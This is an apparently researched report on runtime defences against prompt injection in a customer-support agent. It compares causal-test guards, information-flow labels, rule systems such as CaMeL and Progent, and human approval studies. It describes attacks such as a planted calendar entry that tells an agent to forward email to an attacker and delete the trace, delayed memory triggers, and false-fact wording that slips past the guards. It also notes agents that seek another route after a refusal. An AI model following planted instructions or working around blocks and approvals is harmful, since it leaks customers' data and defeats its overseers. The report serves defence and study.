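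*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) replays each of the agent's steps with the outside text reworded so that it keeps its information but no longer reads as an order. For example, a direct instruction to send a report becomes a description of the request. If the agent still makes essentially the same tool call, AttriGuard allows the original call. Otherwise, it blocks it.

AgentSentry (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which is not the same system as Agent-Sentry, removes suspicious passages instead of rewording them. In one test, the user asked only for a lunch appointment, but a calendar entry told the agent to read the user's unread email, forward it to an attacker and delete the sent message. With the planted text removed, the agent still looked up a contact and created the appointment, so AgentSentry allowed those calls. The agent no longer tried to read the unread email, so AgentSentry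 blocked that call and the agent finished the task without it.

| | CausalArmor | AttriGuard | AgentSentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success in its own paper | 0.29% on average | 0% for fixed attacks, 6.56% and 9.84% for attackers who adapted | 0% in the main test, 11.46% in long workflows |
| Attack success when AgentSentry's developers tested it | 12–13% | 1.5–7.3% | 0% |
| Harmless tasks interrupted in those tests | 45–66% | 21–26% | 2–5% |

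The two rival systems do much worse in the AgentSentry paper than in the papers that introduced them. Zhang et al. used different models and a newer version of the benchmark with more attacks. He et al. had left out 62 cases, including those where the user told the agent to follow whatever a document said. The AgentSentry figures are the best direct comparison until someone without a competing system tests all three, but they aren't neutral, because Zhang et al. had an interest in how their own system compared.

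None of the 949 attacks in the main test succeeded against AgentSentry on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo or Qwen3-Max, so the true success rate for attacks of that kind is below about 0.4%. All three models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026, and most of the attacks were meant to take effect soon after the agent read the planted text.

Delayed attacks were harder to stop. Zhang and colleagues built 96 long workflows in which planted text was activated by a later trigger, stored in memory or spread across several sources. Eleven attacks (11.46%) succeeded against AgentSentry, compared with 37 against CausalArmor and 71 against AttriGuard. AgentSentry did worse as the delay grew. A support agent that saves notes from tickets faces this kind of attack, so the 11.46% rate is more relevant to it than the 0% rate.

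Attackers can also avoid giving orders. He et al. let an automated attacker make up to 200 attempts on each of 61 cases. Every attack that succeeded against AttriGuard aimed to get the agent to visit a particular website. The attacker mentioned that more information was available there, without telling the agent to visit. Visiting a site for information could plausibly be part of the user's task, so the agent still made the call after AttriGuard reworded the text.

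The two attacks that got past AgentSentry in a similar test stated a false recipient as fact. Deleting commands leaves false statements like these in place. If a ticket says that a customer's address has changed, no causal test can establish whether it has, so someone has to check with the customer.

These tests take time. With AgentSentry, harmless tasks took an average of 38 seconds instead of 17 and used about 2.5 times as many tokens. A customer who emailed a ticket won't notice the delay, but one waiting in a live chat might.

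The most useful thing a runtime test could give an investigator is a record made with the real context and the real model. But the defences can also destroy evidence. CausalArmor cleans the planted text in the agent's context and replaces the reasoning that came after it with a placeholder. Kim and colleagues note that this makes problems harder to debug. It would also remove the reasoning that AgentTracer needs to build its graph. A company that uses such a defence should save the blocked call, the result of each test, and the original context before anything edits it.

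## Rules that block or hold high-impact actions

Causal tests are meant to show why an agent is making a tool call. A company can block the agent's most dangerous actions without knowing the cause. If the support agent has no business reason to send customer data to a stranger, software can refuse the email whether T-4821 prompted it, an employee worded a request badly or the model made a mistake.

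### Sorting the agent's actions

How much harm an action can do depends partly on whether staff can reverse it. They can restore an edited field but can't recall an email. The destination matters too, since a message to an unknown address is riskier than a reply to the customer who wrote in. So do the value and number of payments. The risk also depends on what the agent has read in the session, so the email tool is more dangerous after the agent has opened 40 customers' records. Some edits that look harmless, such as a new phone number, can change who has access to an account.

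*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler division into actions with consequences, actions that send data out, and everything else. Its browser tests treated clicking, typing and going to a new address as actions with consequences, but not scrolling or hovering. Going to a new address is included because the address itself can carry stolen data.

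For the agent that handled T-4821, the rules might look like this. The limits are invented, and each company would set its own.

| Action | Outcome | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the ticket and the refund procedure | Allow | Changes nothing and sends nothing |
| Read customer records | Allow within limits | Only the customer named on the ticket |
| Reply on the ticket, or email the customer's address on file | Allow within limits | Only that customer's data |
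| Refund to the card that paid | Allow within limits | Up to $50, once per order, $1,000 a day across all sessions |
| Larger refund to the same card | Hold for approval | High value |
| Change a phone number or email address | Hold for approval | Staff confirm it using the old contact details |
| Email any other outside address | Hold for approval | Nobody can take it back |
| Refund to a different account | Forbid | Staff can do this themselves |
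| Forward a mailbox outside the company | Forbid | Keeps leaking after the session ends |

Under these rules, the software would have held the 09:04 email and the 09:31 phone number change, and blocked the 10:17 forwarding rule. If the agent never needs an action, blocking it is safer than holding it, because nobody can approve it by mistake.

The refund rule relies more on the destination than on the amount. An attacker can keep a payment small, as in the $3 licence scam, but gains little from a refund to somebody else's card. A dishonest customer could still plant text to get their own money back, so the rule also limits refunds per order and per day.

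### Where the check has to run

A system prompt telling the agent never to email strangers doesn't enforce that rule, because the model may give more weight to a planted passage. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from models under nine different defences, in more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each answer before delivery, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Filtering out a few known secrets is easier than recognising every sentence that discloses customer data, but code can easily compare an email's recipient with the address on file.

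The check also has to cover the exact arguments. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), which discusses one of these defences in company settings, points out that if an agent may send email, an injection can use that permission to send data out in a plausible message. The software should therefore check the recipient, body and attachments after it has filled in every value. If the agent can edit the message after the check, the check can't prevent this kind of leak.

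The best place for a check is the system that performs the action. An address such as `partners@` may look internal but forward to outsiders, and the mail server may be the only system that has the list of members. A check on the agent platform also misses any call that doesn't pass through the platform. The Progent paper describes a system that checks tool calls against rules. It can run as a proxy between an agent and outside tools, but the proxy can't protect tools built into the agent. The forwarding rule in the T-4821 case never appeared in the agent trace, so a check on the platform might have missed it too. A mail server set to refuse outside forwarding would have stopped it.

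Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, compare such a check to a reference monitor, an idea from 1970s computer security. A reference monitor must run on every request, resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify.

However, the mail server has no record that the session read a stranger's ticket at 09:02, so a company needs rules on both the platform and the mail server. The platform can apply the rules that depend on the session and then issue a one-time permit tied to the recipient and a hash of the message. The mail server can refuse any email that `support-agent` sends outside the company without a valid permit.

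### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control, another idea from the 1970s, enforces rules that depend on what an agent has read. Software labels every piece of data and works out a label for anything the agent derives from it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applied this to agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES.

The simplest version has two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). The company's instructions and an employee's request are T, and a stranger's ticket is U. If the agent derives *z* from *x* and *y*, then *z* gets the less trusted of their labels:

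label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

Here T ⊔ T = T, and any combination that includes U gives U. By default, a language model's output inherits the least trusted label in its context, because any part of the context may have influenced it. A protected action *f* with arguments *a₁* to *aₙ* may go ahead only if:

label(decision to call f) ⊔ label(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(aₙ) = T

Before 09:02, everything in the support agent's context was T. Reading T-4821 made the context T ⊔ U = U, so the decision to send the 09:04 email was U. The recipient's address came from the ticket and was also U. The body drew on customer records, which were T, but the model wrote it in a U context, so it was U as well. For this email, the rule gives:

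U ⊔ U ⊔ U = U

The software therefore holds the email. It doesn't need to recognise the passage as an injection, and rewording the ticket wouldn't help the attacker. If the agent had saved the address in a memory note and used it a week later, the address would still be U, as long as the memory store kept the label.

Costa and colleagues also label data with the people who may read it. Suppose that staff and Ana may read Ana's record, and staff and Ben may read Ben's. Only staff may then read a text that draws on both. A message *d* may go to a set of recipients *R* only if all of them may read it:

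R ⊆ readers(d)

The address in T-4821 isn't on any customer's list of readers, so the 09:04 email fails this test too. An email to Ana about her own order passes. Kolluri and colleagues allow a call that sends data if it passes either test, so a support agent could answer Ana even after reading her untrusted ticket. Planted text might still influence the answer, but the answer couldn't contain Ben's data.

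### When every session becomes untrusted

A single untrusted sentence makes the whole context U. The support agent starts by opening a ticket, so under the first rule it would need approval for every later refund and record change, even those the customer was entitled to request. The list of permitted readers also shrinks as the agent reads more records. Once it has read both Ana's and Ben's, anything it writes may go only to staff, so the rule blocks even a reply to Ana. Starting a new session for each ticket solves the problem with readers, but the context still becomes U when the agent opens the ticket.

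Costa and colleagues measured how the checks affected task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office tasks with planted attacks. The checks cut the completion rate of a simple agent running on GPT-4o from 99% to 38% on banking tasks and from 93% to 20% on Slack tasks. The rate hardly fell on travel tasks, because the policy let many of their tools run in an untrusted session as long as no confidential data got out.

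FIDES limits the spread by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. Suppose an employee asks the agent to summarise T-4821 and email the summary to a manager:

1. The software retrieves the ticket, stores the text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
2. The planning model asks an isolated model, which has no tools, to summarise the variable.
3. The software stores the summary in another variable, labelled U.
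4. The planning model calls the email tool with the manager's address and the name of the summary variable.
5. The software checks the call, inserts the summary and sends the email.

The planning model never received the ticket, so its decision is trusted. The address is also trusted because it came from the employee. A policy can require both to be trusted while accepting an untrusted message body. The isolated model might follow the planted passage, but the worst it could do is write a bad summary.

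Some tasks require giving the planning model information from the ticket, such as whether the customer wants a refund. The software can then limit the isolated model's answer to a typed field, such as a yes-or-no value or an item from a fixed list. Unlike free text, a one-bit yes-or-no answer cannot contain an injected instruction, so a policy may let it influence a protected action.

Restricting an answer to a type limits how much an attacker can communicate but doesn't make the answer true. Planted text that gets the isolated model to answer "yes" can still start a refund. A field for email addresses offers even less protection because the attacker's address fits the format, so the recipient should come from the customer database. Costa and colleagues left typed answers out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks didn't need them, so FIDES's published results don't measure how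 well typed answers work.

Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES with an agent called Prudentia. Its planning model receives the labels and rules, so it can avoid reading untrusted text when the task doesn't require it. It can also send a person one request to endorse a source, instead of a separate request to approve each action that follows. For an email with a ten-item to-do list, that means one request instead of ten.

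On the AgentDojo tasks that each agent completed using OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals in total. Adding labels reduced that to 32, and FIDES reduced it to 19. With no approvals, Prudentia completed 59% of the tasks, compared with 50% for FIDES and 24% for the agent without labels. These figures assume that reviewers always stop an attack.

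Endorsement would be a poor choice for T-4821. A reviewer who missed the odd passage would release every action it led to, while approving each action separately would give someone another chance to notice the outside address. Endorsement makes more sense for a document with a known owner, such as the refund procedure.

### Four systems

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly than FIDES does. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), one model writes a plan from the user's request, and another, without tools, processes untrusted data. An interpreter tracks where every value came from and checks each tool call. In the published results, as summarised by Narisetty and colleagues, no attack covered by CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% without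 a defence, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens.

After manual review, FIDES also had no successful attacks in AgentDojo, compared with 152 against a simple agent without checks. The benchmark's automatic scoring had counted three, which Costa and colleagues reclassified after reading the logs. Their reasons for such corrections included that the software had blocked the attempt, that the policy permitted the action, and that the attack only changed some text. The zero therefore counts only attacks that broke the policy, and other attacks could still have had an effect. Averaged across the four groups of tasks, FIDES on GPT-4o completed about 50% of tasks, compared with 84% for the simple agent without checks and 42% with them.

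Progent applies rules to tool names and arguments. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a user who asks an agent to do whatever an email from Alice says. At first, the rules allow the agent only to find that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, so a language model proposes letting the agent read mail and post to Slack. A solver, which is software that checks logical statements, compares the calls allowed by the new rules, *A(P′)*, with those allowed by the old ones, *A(P)*. Progent applies the change automatically only if:

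A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The Slack proposal adds permissions, so it needs approval. Once the agent learns the user's Slack name, limiting posts to that name requires no approval because it removes permissions. If a planted message then leads the language model to propose letting the agent email an outsider, the solver flags the new permission, and a person can refuse it.

Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with little loss of completed tasks, even though every request for new permissions was approved in the test. When a person reviewed the rules, the rate fell to zero. Only 6% of rule changes involved new permissions, so a reviewer would have had few to check.

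*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) learns the limits on an agent's actions from its past runs instead of written rules. First, a classifier compares the order of the agent's tool calls and the origin of their arguments with earlier runs. If the result is unclear, the software checks whether sensitive values are familiar and come from trusted sources. A language model judges any cases that are still unclear against the user's request.

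Agent-Sentry can separate cases that a list of approved recipients cannot. In one workplace test, some users want to email a colleague called Lily, while in another task an attacker plants an instruction to email her. A fixed list has to allow both emails or block both. Agent-Sentry blocks the planted request because Lily's address came from retrieved text and the user hadn't asked for an email. But it relies on the agent's own model to report where each value came from. The software cross-checks those reports, which Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

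Agent-Sentry's headline result, blocking 94.3% of attacks while allowing 95.1% of harmless runs, comes from a version fitted and tested on the same data. Results on data held back from fitting are a better guide to what a company would get. On that data, its two versions blocked 91.2% and 93.2% of attacks and allowed 69.1% and 87.1% of harmless runs.

| System | Attack success in its own tests | User tasks completed in its own tests | Results on AgentDyn from Li and colleagues | Cost |
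|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | None within its threat model | 77%, against 84% undefended | 0% of attacks, 0% of tasks | About 2.8 times the tokens |
| FIDES | None that broke its policy | About 50%, against 84% undefended | Not tested | No single figure |
| Progent | 1.0%, against 39.9% undefended | Little changed | 0–1.7% of attacks, 3–25% of tasks | About 15 times the model calls in a later test |
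| Agent-Sentry | 7–9% of attacks that worked undefended | 69–87% of harmless runs allowed | Not tested | 4.3–5.5 seconds per run |

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 longer tasks in which the agent must change its plan after reading something. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require that. CaMeL commits to a plan at the start, so it completed none of the new tasks on any of four models, which made it secure but useless for them. Progent did poorly because its language model struggled to set the right permissions for the 27 to 39 tools in each group of tasks, and its mistakes accumulated until it had blocked almost everything useful.

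Other tests in 2026 gave broadly similar results. *Evolution Under Fire* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also reports that CaMeL completed none of the AgentDyn tasks and stopped all the attacks. Progent completed three of the 60 tasks on GPT-4o-mini and let 66 of 560 attacks through. On a Qwen model, 510 attacks succeeded with Progent, compared with 180 without any defence. A system that only blocks calls shouldn't make an agent so much easier to attack, so this result may reflect a fault in the reproduction. CaMeL did better in a test by Sequeira and colleagues on a mixture of AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks, where it allowed 31% of harmless runs and blocked 99.3% of attacks, but took 26.6 seconds per run.

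Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security company, reran Progent on AgentDojo with a small open model. Progent cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, but it also cut task completion under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%. They then disguised the attacks as necessary steps that the user had already authorised, to try to make Progent's language model loosen the rules. Only 2.6% of these attacks succeeded. This result is mildly encouraging, but the gentler wording may have made the agent less likely to obey.

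A request such as "Deal with T-4821" is closer to AgentDyn than to AgentDojo, because the agent can't plan until it has read the ticket. A company can partly avoid this problem by writing fixed procedures for its most common tickets. For a late delivery, the agent could look up the order, check the refund policy and refund the original card. Unusual tickets would go to staff. Li and colleagues told the agents to finish every task without asking for confirmation, so a company with people available to approve actions could expect more completed work.

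Rules are hardest to write for agents that use a command line. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents, which read files, installed software and contacted servers through one tool that accepted any command. A separate refund tool with fields for the order and amount is much easier to restrict.

### What a formal guarantee leaves out

FIDES guarantees that data with the wrong label can't flow directly into a protected action, however the attacker words the text. No injection detector can guarantee this. But the guarantee holds only if the labels and policy are right and the software checks every route out.

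Labels can be wrong from the start. If an employee pastes T-4821 into a request, the software will normally treat the text as trusted. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it. FIDES and CaMeL also trust tool descriptions, so they don't cover Microsoft's scenario, in which a developer hides an instruction in the description of a bank-check service.

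Indirect leaks also remain possible. If an agent contacts a website only when a customer is in debt, the site's owner learns something from the visit even if the request contains no customer data. FIDES's guarantee does not cover this kind of leak, and the CaMeL paper demonstrates two such leaks in CaMeL itself.

Progent makes the narrower guarantee that an agent's permissions can't grow without approval. It doesn't ensure that the original permissions were sensible. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's security depends on correct and complete rules, which are easy to get wrong. Progent won't stop an attack that uses only permitted calls.

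False content is a problem for these rules, as it was for causal tests, because it may contain no command. For example, an invoice may carry the attacker's account number in the usual place. Under strict labels, the software holds the payment because the account number that determines the recipient is untrusted. But the software can't verify that the number is correct, and a reviewer who compares the payment with the invoice will find that they match. The reviewer has to check the account number against an earlier payment or call the supplier on a phone number already on file.

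Agent-Sentry is more exposed to this, because its final stage looks mainly for commands and claims of authority in places where they don't belong. Sequeira and colleagues concede that it won't reliably stop a fake invoice that looks real.

None of the four systems protects an employee who acts on a misleading summary. The company can at least label summaries that are based on outside text and link to the original. The systems' guarantees also don't cover ordinary mistakes by the agent. In one of FIDES's banking tests, the user asked the agent to change the password if there had been a suspicious transaction. The agent judged a transaction suspicious by its amount, without reading the description, and changed the password. This broke no rule because everything the agent had read was trusted.

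### Emergency settings

When someone reports T-4821, the team may not yet know which sessions read it. Stricter rules can let the agent keep doing some work in the meantime. Experiments on these systems used benchmarks rather than live incidents, so the settings below are a reasonable but untested starting point.

| Action | During the incident |
|---|---|
| Email outside the company | Only fixed acknowledgements to the customer's address on file |
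| Reply on a ticket | Draft only, for an employee to check and send |
| Issue refunds or change contact details | Forbid, and have staff do it |
| Read customer records | Only for tickets that an employee has already read |
| Show images or outside links in answers | Remove them before display |
| Add permissions | Refuse automatically |

A fixed acknowledgement contains only a ticket number and standard wording, so an attacker can't use planted text to add customer data to it. Removing images and links blocks the route used in EchoLeak. After a researcher reported an image leak, Microsoft made a similar change, which blocked the route instead of trying to detect every injection. Microsoft also recommends sensitivity labels and data-loss rules to limit which files Copilot can use, and a team could tighten these limits during an incident.

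Holding every action for approval could soon give staff more requests than they can read carefully. Suppose the agent makes 2,000 changes a day and the normal rules hold 60 of them. At two minutes each, reviewing those 60 takes two hours, while reviewing all 2,000 would take about 67 hours. Blocking refunds for a day and letting customers wait is often better than asking tired reviewers to approve hundreds of refunds.

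Progent has features that are useful in an emergency. A company can write fixed rules that override those its language model generates, and a rule that forbids a call takes priority over a rule at the same level that allows it. The company can also set Progent to refuse all new permissions automatically. In Shi and colleagues' tests, this was the most secure setting that didn't require human involvement.

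During an incident, the team should use Progent's option to stop the agent whenever a call is blocked, after making sure that the platform will save the session's context. By default, Progent gives the agent the reason for the block and suggests trying other tools or arguments. That helps an uncompromised agent finish its work, but an agent following T-4821 might respond to a blocked email by posting the data in a public ticket reply.

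The new rules must also apply to calls that are already waiting. An employee might have approved an email at 11:25, five minutes before the team suspended the exposed sessions, and the mail system might not have sent it yet. The team should cancel unused approvals and recheck every queued call. It can then test the settings by having the agent's account email a test address outside the company. If the email arrives, some route is still bypassing the rules.

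## What human approval catches and misses

Holding emails for approval protects the company only if the reviewer refuses the bad ones. Official guidance relies heavily on human approval, but studies show that reviewers often approve requests they should refuse.

### The six-agency guidance

On 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, including CISA, released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (CISA, 2026). The agencies want a person to approve every high-impact action before an agent carries it out. Their examples are system resets, deletion of critical records and network egress (sending data out of the organisation's network). The T-4821 email is a case of network egress.

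The agencies recommend that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval. An agent that has accepted the instructions in T-4821 might also conclude that the email is too routine to need approval.

The agencies recommend quarantining requests to delete logs or audit records until a person has reviewed and approved them. In one scenario, an agent that installs software patches can write to almost any file. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The agencies also recommend running agents where they can't write to logs at all, which is the better choice for the support agent because it never needs to delete a log.

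Microsoft recommends human approval for account changes, sharing outside the company and access to financial data. It also recommends reviewing changes to a tool's description as carefully as changes to the system prompt. In its scenario about the bank-check service, nothing prompted such a review.

The six agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A support agent that can email customer data and issue refunds arguably falls outside that advice, even if a person must approve those actions. Neither publication estimates how often a reviewer would catch a bad request.

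### How often people approve

The best usage data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a 93% acceptance rate for these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

These approval rates don't measure how often reviewers are wrong. Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful, and approves 970, or 97%. The 30 refusals could include all ten harmful requests or none of them.

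Other figures suggest that users approve requests partly out of habit. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude asked them to approve but only 3% of individual permission requests. It also found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, describes people who gave up reviewing because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. A long run of approvals is therefore poor evidence that someone trusts an agent, and software shouldn't treat it as a reason to widen the agent's permissions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often, so experience doesn't simply make people careless.

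Some approval prompts don't give even an attentive reviewer enough information to spot a harmful action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links user review to 105 of 290 reported incidents. In 80 of them, users had let the agent run everything without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

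### How often reviewers miss a bad request

To measure how often people approve bad requests, researchers have to know in advance which requests are bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding exercise and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less at stake than an employee would, and Anthropic published the result to promote an automated alternative. The decline over a session is more worrying than the average because a busy company approver would face the same repetition.

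The closest experiment to the T-4821 case used 80 volunteers, each reviewing 12 requests, half of them harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Text planted in a vendor's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

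Each volunteer used one of four approval screens:

| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| User's instructions and a log in time order added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

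Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information, and it is uncertain whether rearranging that information helped. After adjustment, the last screen reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. With either screen, reviewers approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on several earlier steps. Even with the best screen, they approved almost a quarter of harmful requests. Half the requests in the study were harmful, and reviewers who see only one harmful request a month may well do worse.

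People outside the software industry made similar errors. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 participants supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 who decided on every action approved 40.3% of those seven. Not all of these approvals were careless. For example, 88% allowed an unrequested call to check on their flight, which most people would probably welcome. But 35% let the agent read private messages that the task didn't require.

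Another group in Yan's study first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions the software asked them about. Yan recruited some of this group later, so the comparison wasn't fully random. Still, a company can easily make the same mistake by choosing "hold for approval" for an action its agent never needs.

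People notice even less when they don't have to make a decision. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 participants do ordinary tasks with agents that an attacker had compromised. One was a mail agent that a malicious email could direct to steal information and delete the evidence. Only 8.6% of participants perceived an attack, although 75.3% had been confident that they could spot AI risks. IT specialists often did worse than others because they concentrated on the agent's process and overlooked the content. An employee who only works alongside the support agent is therefore a weak safeguard.

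In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people programmed with an agent that was set up to sometimes write faulty code that passed the visible checks. They fixed 28 of 71 such faults, and in 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Checking code differs from approving an email, but the study is a warning that a company can't find out how well its reviewers are doing by asking them.

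### Repeated warnings and automation bias

Older research found similar problems. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which few Android users paid attention to permission screens or understood them, and a 2010 field experiment in which people accepted consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. *From Delegation to Action Approval* adds that people pay less attention to a warning each time it appears. However, a large 2013 study of browser warnings found that their effectiveness depended strongly on their design.

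Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendation instead of looking for independent evidence. A reliable agent makes this worse, because a reviewer who has seen 999 good requests reasonably expects the next one to be good. Dissanayake and colleagues trace the problem to Bainbridge's "ironies of automation". Automating routine work turns people into supervisors and takes away the practice they need to step in.

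A reminder helps reviewers only briefly. In one experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The groups were small, but if the effect fades that fast, annual training is unlikely to keep reviewers alert.

Having a person watch an agent can still be useful. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), each participant did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing a web agent, on sites with manipulative designs. According to Hossain and colleagues, oversight helped people avoid the manipulation but also narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

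### An approval request for the 09:04 email

Hossain and colleagues built their best screen on four rules: quote the user's request word for word, show the exact action, state its combined effect, and link every claim to evidence. For the T-4821 email, a screen based on those rules might look like this (the details are invented):

| On the screen | Content | Taken from |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | `records@example.net`, which is on no customer's account | Mail server, checked against the customer database |
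| Data | Names, phone numbers and orders of 31 customers, with the full message one click away | The message waiting on the mail server |
| Original request | "Deal with T-4821", from a support employee at 09:01 | Agent platform's log |
| Company rule | Customer data goes only to that customer's address on file | Written policy |
| Untrusted source | Ticket T-4821, from the public contact form, read at 09:02. The recipient's address appears there and nowhere else in the session | Agent trace |
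| If approved | A stranger receives 31 customers' records, and nobody can recall the email | Mail server and policy |
| If refused | The email stays unsent, the agent stops, and an employee answers the complaint | Agent platform |

The agent writes none of this wording, because planted text could make it describe the email as a reply to the customer. The screen should show the passage from the ticket as plain text, with links disabled and hidden characters visible.

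The original request, "Deal with T-4821", neither permits nor forbids the email, so the screen also shows the company's rule. In a few seconds, a reviewer can then compare the recipient's address with the one on file. Li and colleagues likewise recommend warnings that interrupt people and are easy to verify.

People may also approve a request because they don't know what refusing it would break. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user could recover from an action. It also notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal, so refusing this email should pause the session. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends reviewing high-risk incidents first, including actions a human reviewer has denied. For the support agent, a refusal should therefore alert the response team, who might otherwise not learn about T-4821 for hours.

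Approval dialogs can themselves be misleading, so the company should regularly compare what the screen shows with what the mail server sends.

### Who approves, and what the approval covers

The employee who asked the agent to deal with T-4821 knows best what they wanted, but they also want the ticket closed. Someone outside the support queue should decide whether to approve an email that sends customer data to a new address, and ask the employee about its purpose if necessary. The agent shouldn't choose the approver. If the agent runs with the employee's permissions, the software should also require the approver to sign in separately, or the agent might be able to approve its own request.

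Approvals should expire. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a support-ticket agent that checks its permissions at start-up and keeps relying on the results. When an attacker compromises a connected scheduling tool, those outdated results let the attacker reach account functions that should have required a fresh check. For the support agent, one approval could cover one email for 15 minutes, and lapse at once if the team suspends the session or quarantines the ticket. If nobody answers an approval request, the software should refuse it. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* counted letting the agent's playback continue as approval, which is fine in an experiment, but in a company it would count a reviewer who was away from their desk as having consented.

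The approval must also be limited to what the reviewer saw. If the mail server accepts only emails with a permit tied to a hash of the approved version, any later change will require a new approval. The hash has to cover the recipient and each attachment's name and contents. It won't change if someone edits a linked document after the approval, so the reviewer should approve a fixed copy. Similarly, an address that forwards to a mailing list may reach people who joined the list after the approval.

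The six agencies recommend agreement among several agents for moderate stakes, and human approval on top of that for high stakes. A second reviewer, like a second classifier, helps less when it makes the same mistakes as the first. Anthropic ran its automated reviewer on the same 1,053 dangerous commands, and it let 116 through. The human testers had refused only six of those 116, or about 5%, compared with 13.6% of all the commands. If the errors had been unrelated, the testers would have refused about 16, so the commands the software missed were apparently also harder for people to catch.

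A second approver who looks at the same screen may therefore add little. It would be better if one person read the email and another contacted the customers concerned, using details already on file. Neither should see the other's decision before making their own. This takes time, so a company might require it only when an email contains more than one customer's data.

### 400 requests a day or 20

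Suppose an employee has two hours a day to review the support agent's requests. The company can hold every change the agent makes for approval, which produces 400 requests a day, or use rules to allow the safe actions and hold only 20 a day. Suppose also that in a month of 20 working days, ten planted tickets get the agent to attempt something harmful. These numbers are invented.

| | 400 requests a day | 20 requests a day |
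|---|---|---|
| Time for each request | 18 seconds | 6 minutes |
| Attacks that the rules allow without review | 0 | 2 |
| Attacks that reach the reviewer | 10 | 8 |
| Assumed catch rate | 10% | 75% |
| Attacks caught | 1 | 6 |
| Attacks missed | 9 | 4 |

Holding fewer requests for review prevents more harm in this example, even though two attacks never reach the reviewer. The result depends on the catch rates, and holding all 400 requests would be better if the reviewer caught more than 60% of the attacks among them. Volunteers who used Hossain and colleagues' simplest screen caught 45% of attacks, at about 16 seconds per request, and they had far fewer requests to review. The most detailed screen took about 33 seconds per request, so reviewing 400 would take nearly four hours.

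The 75% catch rate is probably optimistic because it comes from the study's best screen, where half of all requests were harmful, whereas only one in 50 would be here. If the rate for the shorter list were only 40%, the company would miss about seven attacks, still fewer than nine. But if the rules also let through more than two attacks, that advantage could disappear.

Reviewers who used the best screen also turned down about 14% of harmless requests. At that rate, reviewers would wrongly refuse about 55 requests a month with the shorter list, and each refusal might leave a customer waiting.

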